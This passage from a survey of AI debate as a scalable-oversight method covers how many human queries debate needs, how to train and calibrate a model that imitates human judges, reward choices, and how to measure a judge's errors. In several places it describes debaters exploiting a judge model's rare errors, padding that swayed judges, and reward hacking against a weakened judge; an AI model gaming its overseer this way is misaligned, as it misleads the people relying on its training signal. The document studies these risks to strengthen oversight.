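The total number of human queries in a training run depends on the number of debates as well as the number of queries per debate. If each debate needs one query and learning takes ten million debates, people have to answer ten million queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that harder tasks don't need more queries per debate, but they don't bound the number of debates.

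The work on hidden flaws suggests that this number can be large. If Alice gives *q* subclaims at each of *d* levels and Bob picks among them at random, he may find a single flaw only once in *q*^*d* debates, and Alice wins all the others. With prover-estimator debate, the useful signal appears after about ρ^*d* debates, which is far fewer if ρ is much smaller than *q*.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, reach a similar number with simpler rules. Bob first calculates how sensitive Alice's conclusion is to errors in her subclaims, and she loses if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities taken from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person checks the last subclaim reached this way. If Alice's original answer is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. This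 guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

| Argument | Subclaims per level | Levels | Smallest claims | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-step calculation, halved each time | 2 | 14 | 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 16,384 |
| Majority of 99 papers at each level, two-thirds in favour | 99 | 3 | 970,299 | 4 | 1 in 64 |

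Random choice does not help with the calculation, because ρ equals *q*. Bob has to redo the work and find the mistake himself. For the argument from published papers, about 290 debates, each using one human query, would catch a false answer with 99 per cent probability. With eight levels instead of three, the chance that a single debate catches a false answer falls to 1 in 65,536, so a debater who lied every time would lose only about four of the 256,000 debates in the illustrative run.

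Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. The judge and an honest Bob together need at least on the order of ρ^*d* answers from that black box. But people may not have to give all of these answers, because Bob may be able to predict most of them. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one answer from a person, though Bob would have to examine all 970,299 small claims.

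*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards at first and have to work them out from verdicts. In each round, a Proposer answers a question, a Responder argues back, and both see the verdict but never the correct answer. A wrong answer by the Proposer counts as a mistake. If every verdict is right and the debaters cooperate, the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee without using randomness equals the debate learning dimension, a quantity that depends on the set of judges they might face.

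The theorem limits the number of mistakes, but it doesn't give a value for *N*, the number of debates in the run. Every round needs a verdict, and with a dimension of 5, the fifth mistake could come in the tenth round or the ten-millionth.

The paper's results about competition are less favourable to debate. A Responder loses every round against a perfect Proposer, so if it considers only its worst case, every strategy is equally good, including never objecting. As a result, in a small example with one question, the Proposer repeats a wrong answer forever with probability one quarter. Counting only losses that the Responder could have avoided fixes that example, but in another, competing debaters can still get half the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. These examples use worst-case reasoning and don't show that competition fails in practice, because in self-play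 a Responder usually faces a flawed opponent and wins more by objecting.

The result on wrong verdicts is more relevant to imitated judges. For some problems of dimension *d*, *k* wrong verdicts force the learner to make on the order of *k* × *d* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from *k* false ones, it makes *k* mistakes plus smaller terms. If *d* is 20, a hundred wrong verdicts could cause something like 2,000 wrong answers. This is also a worst case, but it suggests that a judge model's error rate may understate the harm it does in training.

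### Arguments outside the theory

A contract is harder to divide into steps than a calculation. A clause may be harmless by itself but contradict another one fifty pages later. The theory allows for this by showing the judge everything that the disputed step depends on, but then the judge may have to read several pages to answer one query. The theory also assumes that a person with enough time could verify the full written argument, so it doesn't cover expertise that nobody knows how to write down.

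People must also be able to judge the step correctly without the rest of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a favourable example, in which a dispute over a long piece of code narrows to a fact anyone can look up, the version of a software library in use. Whether a flaw is serious enough to exclude a study depends much more on context. Encouragingly, Michael and colleagues' judges did well after seeing only a small fraction of each story, but they read whole debates and could ask questions.

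The remaining assumption is that the honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Prover-estimator debate weakens this assumption, but it requires arguments to be stable, meaning that a small error doesn't change the conclusion. Evidence drawn from many studies fits this requirement better than a contract, where a single comma can matter.

### Whether single steps are easier to imitate

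A model can probably imitate human judgment of one step more easily than a verdict on a whole debate. The question is shorter and leaves less room for persuasion, such as the padding that swayed the judge in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs. At two minutes per check, a developer can also collect ten human answers in the time it takes to get one 20-minute verdict. The 2023 theory also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers to such questions very accurately. If they can, a judge model of similar ability should be able to predict them too.

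The debaters choose which step the judge sees, so they can exploit rare errors. If a model imitating the judge is right about 99 per cent of steps, and Alice honestly writes out an argument of 10,000 steps, the model would wrongly reject about 100 of them. Bob, arguing dishonestly, wins if he can find any one of them. The error rate would have to be about one in a million for a 99 per cent chance that no such step exists. Human judges have the same weakness, but debaters can face the same model hundreds of thousands of times and learn where it fails.

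A developer could reduce the problem by having a trusted program make the random draws in Li and colleagues' protocol. Bob could then no longer steer towards a bad step, and the judge would wrongly reject an honest step in only about one debate in a hundred. A dishonest Alice could still word her own steps to exploit the judge's errors. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expected that the oracle would in practice be a flawed model of human judgment, and they left open which arguments debate can verify when some of the oracle's answers are wrong.

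## Training a model to imitate human judges

Developers train a model to imitate a human judge in much the same way whether it will judge single steps or whole debates. The method dates back to Christiano and colleagues in 2017, and its best-documented use in debate is the judge that Arnesen and colleagues built in 2024. A developer today would face the same choices they did, although their models are long out of date.

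### Questions, debaters and transcripts

The questions should resemble those the debaters will train on. If some have known answers, the developer can check whether the model's verdict was correct as well as whether a person would have given it. But developers want debate mainly for questions without known answers, and a judge trained only on checkable questions may do worse on the others. Arnesen and colleagues used questions about stories hidden from the judge, as Michael and colleagues had.

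The training debates can come from people or from models. Skilled people argue well, but each debate requires two debaters as well as a human judge. Models write transcripts for very little money, and their arguments are more like those the judge model will later evaluate. Arnesen and colleagues paid for neither, because they reused transcripts and verdicts from two earlier experiments. One set came from Michael and colleagues' human debates. The other came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which GPT-4-Turbo wrote 32 drafts of each speech and submitted the best. Arnesen and colleagues then trained debaters using a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but did not train the judge model on any of that model's debates.

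### Collecting the verdicts

A judge can name a winner or state a probability. A probability gives more information, since a judge who is 55 per cent sure of Bob and one who is 95 per cent sure would both name Bob as the winner. Confidence also helps predict accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges were right 61.3 per cent of the time after a debate, but 74 per cent of the time when they put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. However, one person's 80 may be another's 95, a problem that naming a winner avoids. Asking for both takes a few extra seconds, and the developer can ignore the confidence later if it proves unreliable.

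The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used gives judges a reason to report their real confidence. A judge who thinks Bob has an 80 per cent chance of being right can expect −0.72 points from reporting 80 per cent and −0.92 from reporting 95, before the penalty for extra rounds. The judges in their study were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident near the top of the scale. Computing the score requires the correct answer, so a developer can't use this incentive on questions without a known answer.

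A developer who can collect 5,000 verdicts could get one on each of 5,000 debates or three on each of about 1,670. For training, one verdict on each of many debates is usually better, because the random errors of individual judges average out and the model sees a wider range of arguments. Some debates still need more than one verdict so that the developer can measure how often people agree with each other. Suppose that on every debate nine people in ten would give the same verdict. Two people picked at random would then agree 82 per cent of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority verdict would match a single person only 90 per cent of the time. Without repeated verdicts, the developer might attribute the other 10 per cent to errors by the model.

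For this purpose, it should be enough to collect three or more verdicts on each of a few hundred debates and one verdict on each of the others. The judges should vote separately. When Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss a debate after judging it, accuracy barely changed (63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after).

The developer must also decide whose judgment to imitate. A model trained on everyone's verdicts with equal weight predicts a typical judge, including the mistakes. If a dishonest argument fools seven people in ten, the model will give it about a 70 per cent chance of winning, and training will reward it. Irving and colleagues suggested giving more weight to better judges, identified by comparing each person with the majority or by testing them separately. Separate tests seem safer, because comparison with the majority would mark down the three judges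 in this example who were not fooled. Equal weighting, however, gives the model more verdicts to learn from and makes the result depend less on the habits of a few people.

Each verdict should also be based on the same text that the model sees. For the consultancies they took from the GPT-4-Turbo experiments, Arnesen and colleagues showed the model only the first round of speeches but used the verdict that the human judge gave after the third, so the model had to predict reactions to arguments it could not read. They argued that later verdicts are more accurate and that extra rounds had made little difference in earlier studies.

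### Holding out questions and debaters

Before training, the developer sets aside some verdicts for testing. None of these should come from debates about a source text used in training. Choosing them at random would make the model look better than it is, because it could do well on one debate by remembering another about the same story. Two such debates share a plot and many quotations, and if they are on the same question, they also share the correct answer. Arnesen and colleagues left out test questions that shared a story with a training transcript, which left 433 questions.

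Holding out whole debaters shows whether the judge can handle an unfamiliar way of arguing. Suppose five debaters each argue against a copy of themselves, one debate per question, on the same 1,000 questions. Setting aside a fifth of the questions and one debater divides the 5,000 debates like this:

| | Familiar debater | New debater |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | 3,200 (training) | 800 |
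| New question | 800 | 200 |

The 200 debates with both a new question and a new debater best indicate how well the judge will perform in use. The split leaves 36 per cent of the verdicts out of training, but the developer can train a final version on all 5,000 after testing.

A related problem arises when the judge trains on debates about questions that the debaters have already trained on. The debaters' arguments may then be better informed than the ones the judge will see in use. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), which describes a system that detects scam videos through debate, avoids this by splitting the training videos into two halves. A debater trained on one half writes debates about the other half, and the judge trains on those debates. The final debater then trains on all the videos. The same split would work for a model trained to imitate a human judge.

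### Fitting the model to the verdicts

The model reads a transcript and gives a probability *p* that the person chose Bob. If *y* is the probability that the person gave to Bob, the cross-entropy loss for that debate is

*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Suppose someone who has read the debate about Bali and Alaska gives Bob 80 per cent, so *y* is 0.8, and the model gives him 60 per cent. The loss is −(0.8 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4), or 0.592. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to the next debates. If the person only names a winner, *y* is 1 for Bob and 0 for Alice.

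| Model's probability for Bob | Loss if the person gave Bob 80 per cent | Loss if the person only chose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.511 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.051 |

When a human judge states a probability, the loss is lowest if the model gives the same one, so if the judge said 60 per cent, answering 95 is worse than answering 60. When the judge only picks a side, the loss keeps falling as the model approaches certainty in that side. Only similar debates in which people chose the other side counteract this. If there are few verdicts and the model trains on them many times, it can become far too confident.

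Michael and colleagues scored their human judges with the same formula, apart from the base of the logarithm and the penalty for extra rounds. They compared the judge's probability with the correct answer, whereas training a model to imitate judges compares its probability with a person's verdict. The model therefore scores better by agreeing with people even when they are wrong. Arnesen and colleagues estimated that roughly a tenth of the verdicts in their training data might be incorrect.

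A small judge model is cheaper to run, but a large one should need fewer human verdicts for training because it can already follow most arguments. A large model may also be harder to exploit, since reward hacking set in sooner in Kenton and colleagues' experiments when the judge was weakened. The savings from using a small model matter little when a human verdict costs $10 and a machine verdict a few cents. Trust is a better reason to choose a small model. A developer training its most capable model has nothing stronger to use as the judge, and may prefer an older, weaker model whose behaviour it knows well.

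Arnesen and colleagues used a large model, GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge and fine-tuned it through OpenAI's commercial service on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. Each label recorded which debater the human judge believed and how confident the judge was, from 50 to 100 per cent.

### Checking calibration

A model trained to imitate a human judge can be calibrated to how often people choose an answer or to how often that answer is correct, and these rates can differ. If people side with one debater, Bob, in 90 per cent of debates of a certain kind, but he is right in only 70 per cent, a perfect imitation gives him a probability of 90 per cent.

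To check whether the model's probabilities match people's choices, the developer groups the held-out debates by the probability the model gave. In 200 debates where the model gave one side about 70 per cent, people should have chosen that side about 140 times, though chance alone could easily move the count by a dozen. If the model is overconfident throughout, the developer can divide its log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), by a constant chosen on held-out debates. For example, if people agree with the model only 80 per cent of the time when it gives a side 95 per cent, dividing by about 2.1 turns 95 into 80. The correction never changes which side has the higher probability.

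Arnesen and colleagues found that it mattered how they obtained the judge's probabilities. When they asked the original GPT-4-Turbo to write down a percentage, its answers were overconfident. After fine-tuning, they got the best results by instead using the probability that the model assigned to each debater's name as the next word of its answer. Before fine-tuning, these probabilities had clustered near 0 and 1. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated on both held-out debates and held-out consultancies. The researchers show the improvement in graphs and call the final calibration near ideal, but they don't give before-and-after figures in the text.

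The fine-tuned judge was less well calibrated on new debaters than on familiar ones. Before fine-tuning, the judge had sided with consultants 72 per cent of the time, 22 points above the 50 per cent expected of a well-calibrated judge. After fine-tuning, it sided with the early Llama consultant 36 per cent of the time, 14 points below that rate. The researchers suspected that the Llama model's speeches were too unlike the ones the judge had been trained on, which came from people and GPT-4-Turbo consultants.

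### Turning the probability into a reward

The simplest reward for each debater is the probability the judge assigns to them. If the judge gives Bob 0.7, Bob receives 0.7 and Alice receives 0.3. A developer could instead reward only the winner, or use the logarithm of the probability or the log-odds.

These choices give different rewards for the same verdicts. A speech that raises Bob's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 gains 0.10 when the reward is the probability, and one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.99 gains 0.09. In log-odds the gains are 0.4 and 2.4. Rewarding log-odds therefore encourages a debater who is already winning to seek near certainty, and it turns a small calibration error in a probability near 1 into a large error in the reward.

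Arnesen and colleagues compared these options in a preliminary round of training. They had the debater write two versions of a speech, continued the debate from each, and averaged the judge's final confidence over each version's continuations. The learning algorithm, a form of direct preference optimisation, then made the better version more likely. The standard algorithm uses only which version was better, but theirs also used the size of the difference, through a target probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7*d*)), where *d* is the difference in the judge's confidence. The target preference for the better version was 67 per cent if the two ended at 0.8 and 0.7, and 94 per cent if they ended at 0.9 and 0.5.

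Debaters trained on log-odds beat those trained on the winner alone in 71 per cent of debates, and those trained on log-probability did so in 67 per cent. Against debaters trained on the plain probability, they won 42 and 41 per cent respectively. Using the judge's confidence therefore helped debaters win, and the plain probability worked best. These figures measure how often debaters won, but not whether they helped the judge find the right answer.

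### Did training against the imitated judge help?

The main run had two stages, each with 1,252 questions. Every question produced two debates, and the alternative speeches branched each debate into four transcripts for the judge. That comes to about 20,000 machine verdicts in all, or 12 for every transcript from which the judge had learned. At the 20 minutes and $30 an hour assumed earlier, people would have needed about 6,700 hours and $200,000 to give the same verdicts. (These debates had only two turns a side, so the true figure might be half that.)

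The first version of the debater won an estimated 31 per cent of debates against the other versions, and the final version 67 per cent. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate in debates between two copies of the final version than in debates between two copies of the first. This gain was small but far too consistent to be chance, and neither the debaters nor the judge had used an answer key. Accuracy also rose on the harder questions, those where the early debater would have chosen to defend the wrong answer. Training consultants in the same way did not improve judge accuracy.

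The judge in these tests was again a model, so the result shows that better debaters helped that model, but not whether they would have helped people as much. There is also some doubt about why they helped. The judge averaged 77 per cent accuracy in debates and 75 per cent when it read the same number of speeches by two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Debates with one turn per side, which allow no replies, gave the same accuracy as debates with two. Either the debaters' rebuttals were poor or the judge made little use of them. If the judge made little use of them, training gives debaters hardly any reason to refute lies, and debate is supposed to work because lies are easy to refute.

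An earlier experiment, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), was less encouraging. Radhakrishnan trained Claude 2 models to argue about the same kind of hidden story and rewarded them by the difference between the judge's log-odds-like scores for the two answers. Later versions beat earlier ones, but stronger debaters had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. Radhakrishnan thought the models of the time were probably too weak to show such an effect.

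Accuracy did rise in that experiment when the judge trained alongside the debaters, from 73.1 per cent at the start to 77.7 per cent after 50 steps. But that judge learned from the correct answers rather than from human verdicts, so it was not an imitated judge. Irving and colleagues had warned against training judge and debaters together as a test of debate, because it assumes that someone knows the truth during the game, an assumption debate is meant to avoid.

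The two experiments also used different learning algorithms, and Radhakrishnan's debaters each made one speech without seeing the opponent's. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that imitating people is better than learning from an answer key. The earlier experiment did include a control worth copying, a "blind" judge trained on the same material but shown only the questions and answers. It scored 67 per cent on new questions, ten points below the judge that saw the arguments. The gap shows that that judge was using the debate. If a blind model predicted human verdicts nearly as well as an imitated judge did, the imitated judge would probably be guessing from the question.

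### How many verdicts does a judge need?

Two learning curves would test Irving and colleagues' claim that a judge needs less data than the debaters. The developer would train the judge on 400 verdicts, then 800, 1,600 and 3,200, and plot its loss on held-out debates to see where the curve flattens. A second curve would show how many debates the debaters need before they stop improving. The held-out debates should include some by well-trained debaters, because a judge might need very few verdicts to learn to judge the clumsy arguments of debaters early in training.

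The 2024 experiment tested only one amount of training data for the judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained the judge on 1,611 transcripts, and the debaters on 2,574 example speeches and then about 15,000 pairs of their own. The proportions agree with the claim, but nobody varied them, so a tenth of the verdicts might have been enough, or ten times as many might have produced a much better judge. There were also probably fewer separate debates than transcripts. The paper's debate data came from 432 debates, so many of the 851 debate transcripts must have overlapped.

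A bigger problem is that the judge was a far more capable model than the debaters, which is the reverse of what a test of the claim requires. Earlier work had found that GPT-4-Turbo could already judge such debates accurately without fine-tuning, and training on the human verdicts mostly corrected its overconfidence and its tendency to agree. Sixteen hundred transcripts may be enough to adjust an ability a model already has but far too few to teach a weaker model to follow arguments that are beyond it.

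Radhakrishnan's judge was 73.1 per cent accurate at the start of training, 74.7 per cent after 25 steps and 77.7 per cent after 50, so its accuracy was still rising at the end. It learned from the correct answers to 1,586 training questions, so the results are only weak evidence about learning from human verdicts. But nothing in them suggests that a judge of this kind learns all it can from a few hundred examples.

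Kenton and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2026. They kept the mathematical solutions fixed and trained the same model on two tasks, using correct answers as the training signal in both. The model learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved slowly at persuading a separate, unchanging judge of the true verdict. This fits the claim that judging is easier to learn than arguing. However, the researchers suspected that the judge was hard to persuade or gave noisy feedback, in which case the slow progress reflects the judge more than the difficulty of arguing. The model that learned to classify was also the stronger one, and it learned to recognise correct mathematics, which is a different skill from predicting what a person will find convincing.

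The evidence suggests that a capable model can learn to judge reading-comprehension debates usably well from about a thousand human verdicts. For other subjects, or for a judge much weaker than the debaters, the earlier cost estimate's figure of 5,000 verdicts is still a guess. A developer can cheaply find out how many are needed by collecting verdicts in batches and stopping when doubling the number of verdicts no longer lowers the held-out loss.

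### Imitated or prompted judge

Recent experimenters have mostly used prompted judges. No debate training run published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used live human judges or a judge fitted to human verdicts. Carro and colleagues used 507 human judges but trained no debaters. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against a prompted judge, as did Wells and colleagues in a parallel experiment on easier mathematics problems.

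Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as stand-ins for human judges. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* gives the usual reason, that reinforcement learning is practical only if the judge is fast and works at scale. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, likewise used weaker open-weight models as judges, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters. A model trained to imitate human judges would have been just as fast in all these cases, but the experimenters would have had to collect human verdicts to train it.

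A prompted judge saves the cost of collecting human labels, and the saving recurs. Developers usually collect these labels before training, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that they fit the model being trained less and less well as it changes. A prompted judge isn't trained on human verdicts that can go out of date, and the developer can replace it with a newer model in an afternoon. It may also avoid some of the mistakes that a model trained to imitate human judges copies from them.

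In debates, fine-tuning a judge on human verdicts may change the results less than one would expect. Arnesen and colleagues also had an unmodified GPT-4o judge their debaters, and the win rates from its verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the fine-tuned judge, so the two would have ranked the debaters in almost the same order. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. Even in debates, the two models may make the same mistakes because they come from the same company, and they could agree on which debaters are strongest but disagree on individual debates.

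The weakness of a prompted judge is that nobody has measured how closely its verdicts match people's. Better instructions don't reliably make them match. Carro and colleagues tried to imitate people with mistaken beliefs by writing those beliefs into the judge's instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judges' accuracy rose from 3.5 per cent before the debate to 20.2 per cent after it, but with GPT-5.2 it fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. A developer could not have told from the instructions which model would revise its verdicts as people do.

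Testing whether a prompted judge is good enough takes human verdicts, though many fewer than training does. At the earlier rates, 500 would cost about $5,000, against $50,000 for the full 5,000. It makes sense to collect those 500 first, on held-out questions and debaters, and try several prompted judges on them. If one predicts people's verdicts about as well as the consistency of repeated verdicts allows, training an imitated judge would add little. If all of them fall well short, the developer has evidence that the rest are worth paying for.

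## Measuring the errors of an imitated judge

Comparing a model's verdicts with a few hundred human ones shows how often the two agree, but not how often the model is right, because people make mistakes too and the model may share them.

### Truth, human verdict and model verdict

Suppose people are right in 85 per cent of debates and the model matches their verdict in 90 per cent. If each question has two possible answers, the model's accuracy lies between 75 and 95 per cent.

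The range is wide because whenever a person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. In 100 debates they disagree on 10. If people were wrong in all 10, the model has corrected 10 of their 15 mistakes and is right 95 times. If people were right in all 10, the model has kept their 15 mistakes and added 10 more. In general,

*model accuracy = h − d + 2c*

where *h* is human accuracy, *d* is the share of debates on which the two disagree, and *c* is the share on which they disagree and the model is right. If the model is equally likely to depart from people whether they are right or wrong, *c* is 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.015, and the model's accuracy is 78 per cent.

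| In 1,000 debates, the model departs from people | Both right | Only people right | Only the model right | Both wrong | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only where they are right | 750 | 100 | 0 | 150 | 75% |
| regardless of whether they are right | 765 | 85 | 15 | 135 | 78% |
| equally often in each direction | 800 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 85% |
| only where they are wrong | 850 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 95% |

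Agreement is 90 per cent in every row, so a developer can't use it to determine which row describes the model. If all the errors were random, training with a judge that is 75 per cent accurate would take four times as many debates as training with a perfect judge, and training with one that is 95 per cent accurate would take about 1.2 times as many.

More agreement isn't always better either. A model that matched people every time would be right 85 per cent of the time, ten points less often than the model in the last row. In the third row, the model is as accurate as people, and they are wrong together in 100 of the 1,000 debates. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would be wrong together in only about 23 and would agree less than 75 per cent of the time. High agreement with fallible people is therefore a sign that the model shares many of their mistakes.

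*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes the same division. It leaves out random errors, which should average out during training, and requires two claims about systematic ones: that human judgments don't depart too far from reality, and that simulated judgments don't depart too far from human ones. An agreement test addresses the second claim and needs no answer key, so a developer can run it on any subject. For the first claim, the paper suggests comparing human judgments with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but warns that the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers.

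### Where the errors come from

An imitated judge can be wrong for at least five reasons, and imitation is responsible for only three of them.

| Source of error | Does imitation add it? | How a developer can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Human bias | No, but the model copies it | Questions with known answers, or pairs of debates that differ only in something irrelevant |
| Human noise | No, and the model can average it out | Several verdicts on the same debate |
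| Poor fit, where the model can't follow what persuaded people | Yes | High loss even on the training debates |
| Too little data | Yes | Much higher loss on held-out debates than on training debates |
| Distribution shift | Yes | Loss that rises on debates from newer debaters or on new subjects |

Averaging out noise can make a model more accurate than the people it imitates. Suppose that in 90 per cent of debates nine people in ten give the right verdict, and in the other 10 per cent only four in ten do. A person picked at random is right 85 per cent of the time. A model that always picks the majority verdict is right 90 per cent of the time, although it agrees with a randomly picked person only 87 per cent of the time.

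The model's remaining mistakes all come from debates that mislead most people. It gets these debates wrong every time, while a person would sometimes get them right. This is another reason to use the judge's probability as the reward. If 60% of people would pick the wrong side, a well-calibrated model gives that side 0.6, whereas naming a winner gives it the full reward.

The human error rate alone is also a poor guide to how much harm copying human judges does. Michael and colleagues tagged each wrong verdict in their human debates with one or more likely causes. In 38 per cent of these verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29 per cent the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition. Judges often miss an argument by chance, when another reader might well have caught it, so these errors should mostly average out, but a false intuition is likely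 to mislead many readers in the same way, and a model will learn it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* attributes most wrong verdicts in debates to the debater arguing for the correct answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations. The judge may have been right about who argued better and wrong only about the answer. A model that copies such verdicts learns to reward good arguments, as training requires, and the error should shrink as the debaters improve.

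Some human verdicts also depend on knowledge that isn't in the transcript. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and concluded that the human evaluators probably succeeded partly because of knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A judge model without that knowledge can't reproduce the verdicts that relied on it, however many examples it is trained on, and its errors look like poor fit.

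### Running the agreement test

For the test, a person and the model judge the same debates from the same text, and the person doesn't see the model's verdict. The number of debates needed to estimate an agreement rate *a* to within a margin *m*, with 95 per cent confidence, is

*n = 1.96² × a × (1 − a) ÷ m²*

If a model agrees with human judges 90 per cent of the time, measuring that rate to within three percentage points takes 384 debates. At 20 minutes and $10 per verdict, judging them takes 128 hours and costs $3,840. A margin of one point takes about 3,460 debates and costs nearly $35,000. Some of the debates also need a second human verdict to measure how consistent people are, because their inconsistency limits how often any model can match them.

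The debates should be a random sample of those the current debaters produce. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that a developer can always find out which questions reach the judge by watching the trained debaters, whatever questions people normally answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives a related warning about experiments with known answers: if the debaters have had little practice, honest debaters may win only because nobody has yet learned to lie well. For the same reason, a judge tested on early, unskilled debates would look better than it is.

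Correct answers can be expensive to establish, but to compare the model's accuracy with a person's, experts need to examine only the debates on which the two disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those debates don't affect the difference in accuracy. If they agree on 90 per cent of 384 debates, they disagree on about 38. If the experts side with people in 32 of those and with the model in 6, the model is about seven percentage points less accurate, with a margin of error of roughly three points. Measuring either judge's own accuracy still requires known answers for some of the debates on which they agree.

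An overall agreement rate can hide a serious weakness. A judge that matches people in 95 per cent of short debates but only 70 per cent of long ones still scores 90 per cent if a fifth of the debates are long, and training may then push the debaters towards longer debates. The developer should at least break the results down by topic, by length and by which side was true. But five topics, two lengths and two sides make 20 groups, with about 19 debates in each, and the margin of error for each group is around 13 points. The developer would do better to choose a few comparisons in advance and collect several hundred verdicts for each one that matters.

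*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows that a judge's errors can depend on which side was right. In its experiments, one model proposed an answer, a critic could attack it, and a prompted judge accepted or rejected it. Accepting wrong answers accounted for at least 70 per cent of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats that the researchers reviewed. In one set of 982 debates, the judge was wrong 16.9 per cent of the time, accepting a wrong answer in 13.5 per cent of debates and rejecting a right one in 3.4 per cent. Such a judge rewards debaters too much for proposing answers and too little for criticising them. Since these shares also depend on how often the proposals were right, a developer should calculate the error rate separately for right and wrong proposals, then check whether human judges have the same bias.

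A developer can detect some errors even when nobody knows the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a hiring experiment in which researchers sent employers around 5,000 résumés with names varied to suggest different races. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a call, but the decision shouldn't have depended on the name. Similarly, a developer can swap the debaters' labels or reword a statement without changing its content, and count how often the model's verdict changes. These checks require no human verdicts, but they catch only the errors that someone has thought of. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe AI systems that solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways, so it also helps to read the disputed debates without a theory about what went wrong.

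### Studies with human and model judges

Published comparisons of human and model judges have mostly used prompted models. In the 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters, people gave 953 verdicts, of which 161 were wrong. They erred in 12 per cent of debates and 22 per cent of consultancies. Debate helped both human and model judges. Those models are now old, and because they couldn't have known the hidden stories, the result is weak evidence about judges that already know a good deal about the subject.

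Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates from their 2024 study that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had misjudged. Twelve were logic puzzles, and the judge's own faulty logic caused 11 of those errors, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12 came from a set of questions about common misconceptions, and six of those were ambiguous. A careful person might well have avoided the logical errors but would probably have struggled with the ambiguous questions too. Current models make fewer basic mistakes, but errors peculiar to the model are still distinct from errors that come from the question.

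Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives two reasons to be cautious about substituting weaker models for people. The models may reason about arguments so poorly that the training signal becomes very noisy, and the gap between a weak model and a strong one may not resemble the gap between people and a superhuman system.

The most detailed recent comparison is the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 claims about subjects such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, with three turns a side and at most 100 words per turn. The judges chose an answer before and after the debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but the reported percentages imply that these figures come from only about 90 of the study's 507 people, so the second has a margin of error of about ten points.

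Without any instructions about what to believe, only one of five large models, GPT-5.2, improved significantly with debate. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The researchers think the large models had little room to improve because the relevant facts were probably in their training data. They found no gain from debate in the small models.

This doesn't measure imitation error, because the models were all prompted to judge, not trained to imitate people. Before the debate, the large models were right roughly 85 to 93 per cent of the time and people 41 per cent. That difference alone makes the models poor stand-ins. GPT-5.2 was right 90.4 per cent of the time after the debate, so it could agree with people, who were right 57.6 per cent of the time, in at most 67 per cent of debates. It may be the better judge for many purposes, but its verdicts don't show what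 would persuade a person.

Bringing the models down to human accuracy didn't make them behave like people either. When the researchers wrote beliefs about each topic into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions, half of them true and half false, its accuracy after the debate was 50.8 per cent, close to the human figure. But accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent for judges given true beliefs and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent for those given false ones. Debate mostly confirmed what each judge already believed, whereas among people it corrected false beliefs much more often than it overturned true ones.

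It is an open question whether fine-tuning on human verdicts would close this gap. Investigating it would be fairly cheap, because Carro and colleagues have released their data and a developer could test an imitated judge on those existing verdicts. If the agreement rate were near 90 per cent, the 90 or so verdicts from the main debate condition would be enough to estimate it to within about six percentage points.

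### Biases that an agreement test can't find

If people and the model make the same mistake, an agreement test counts it as a success. The best measurement of how large such a shared mistake might be comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a debater could win more often by changing how it presented a case without changing the evidence.

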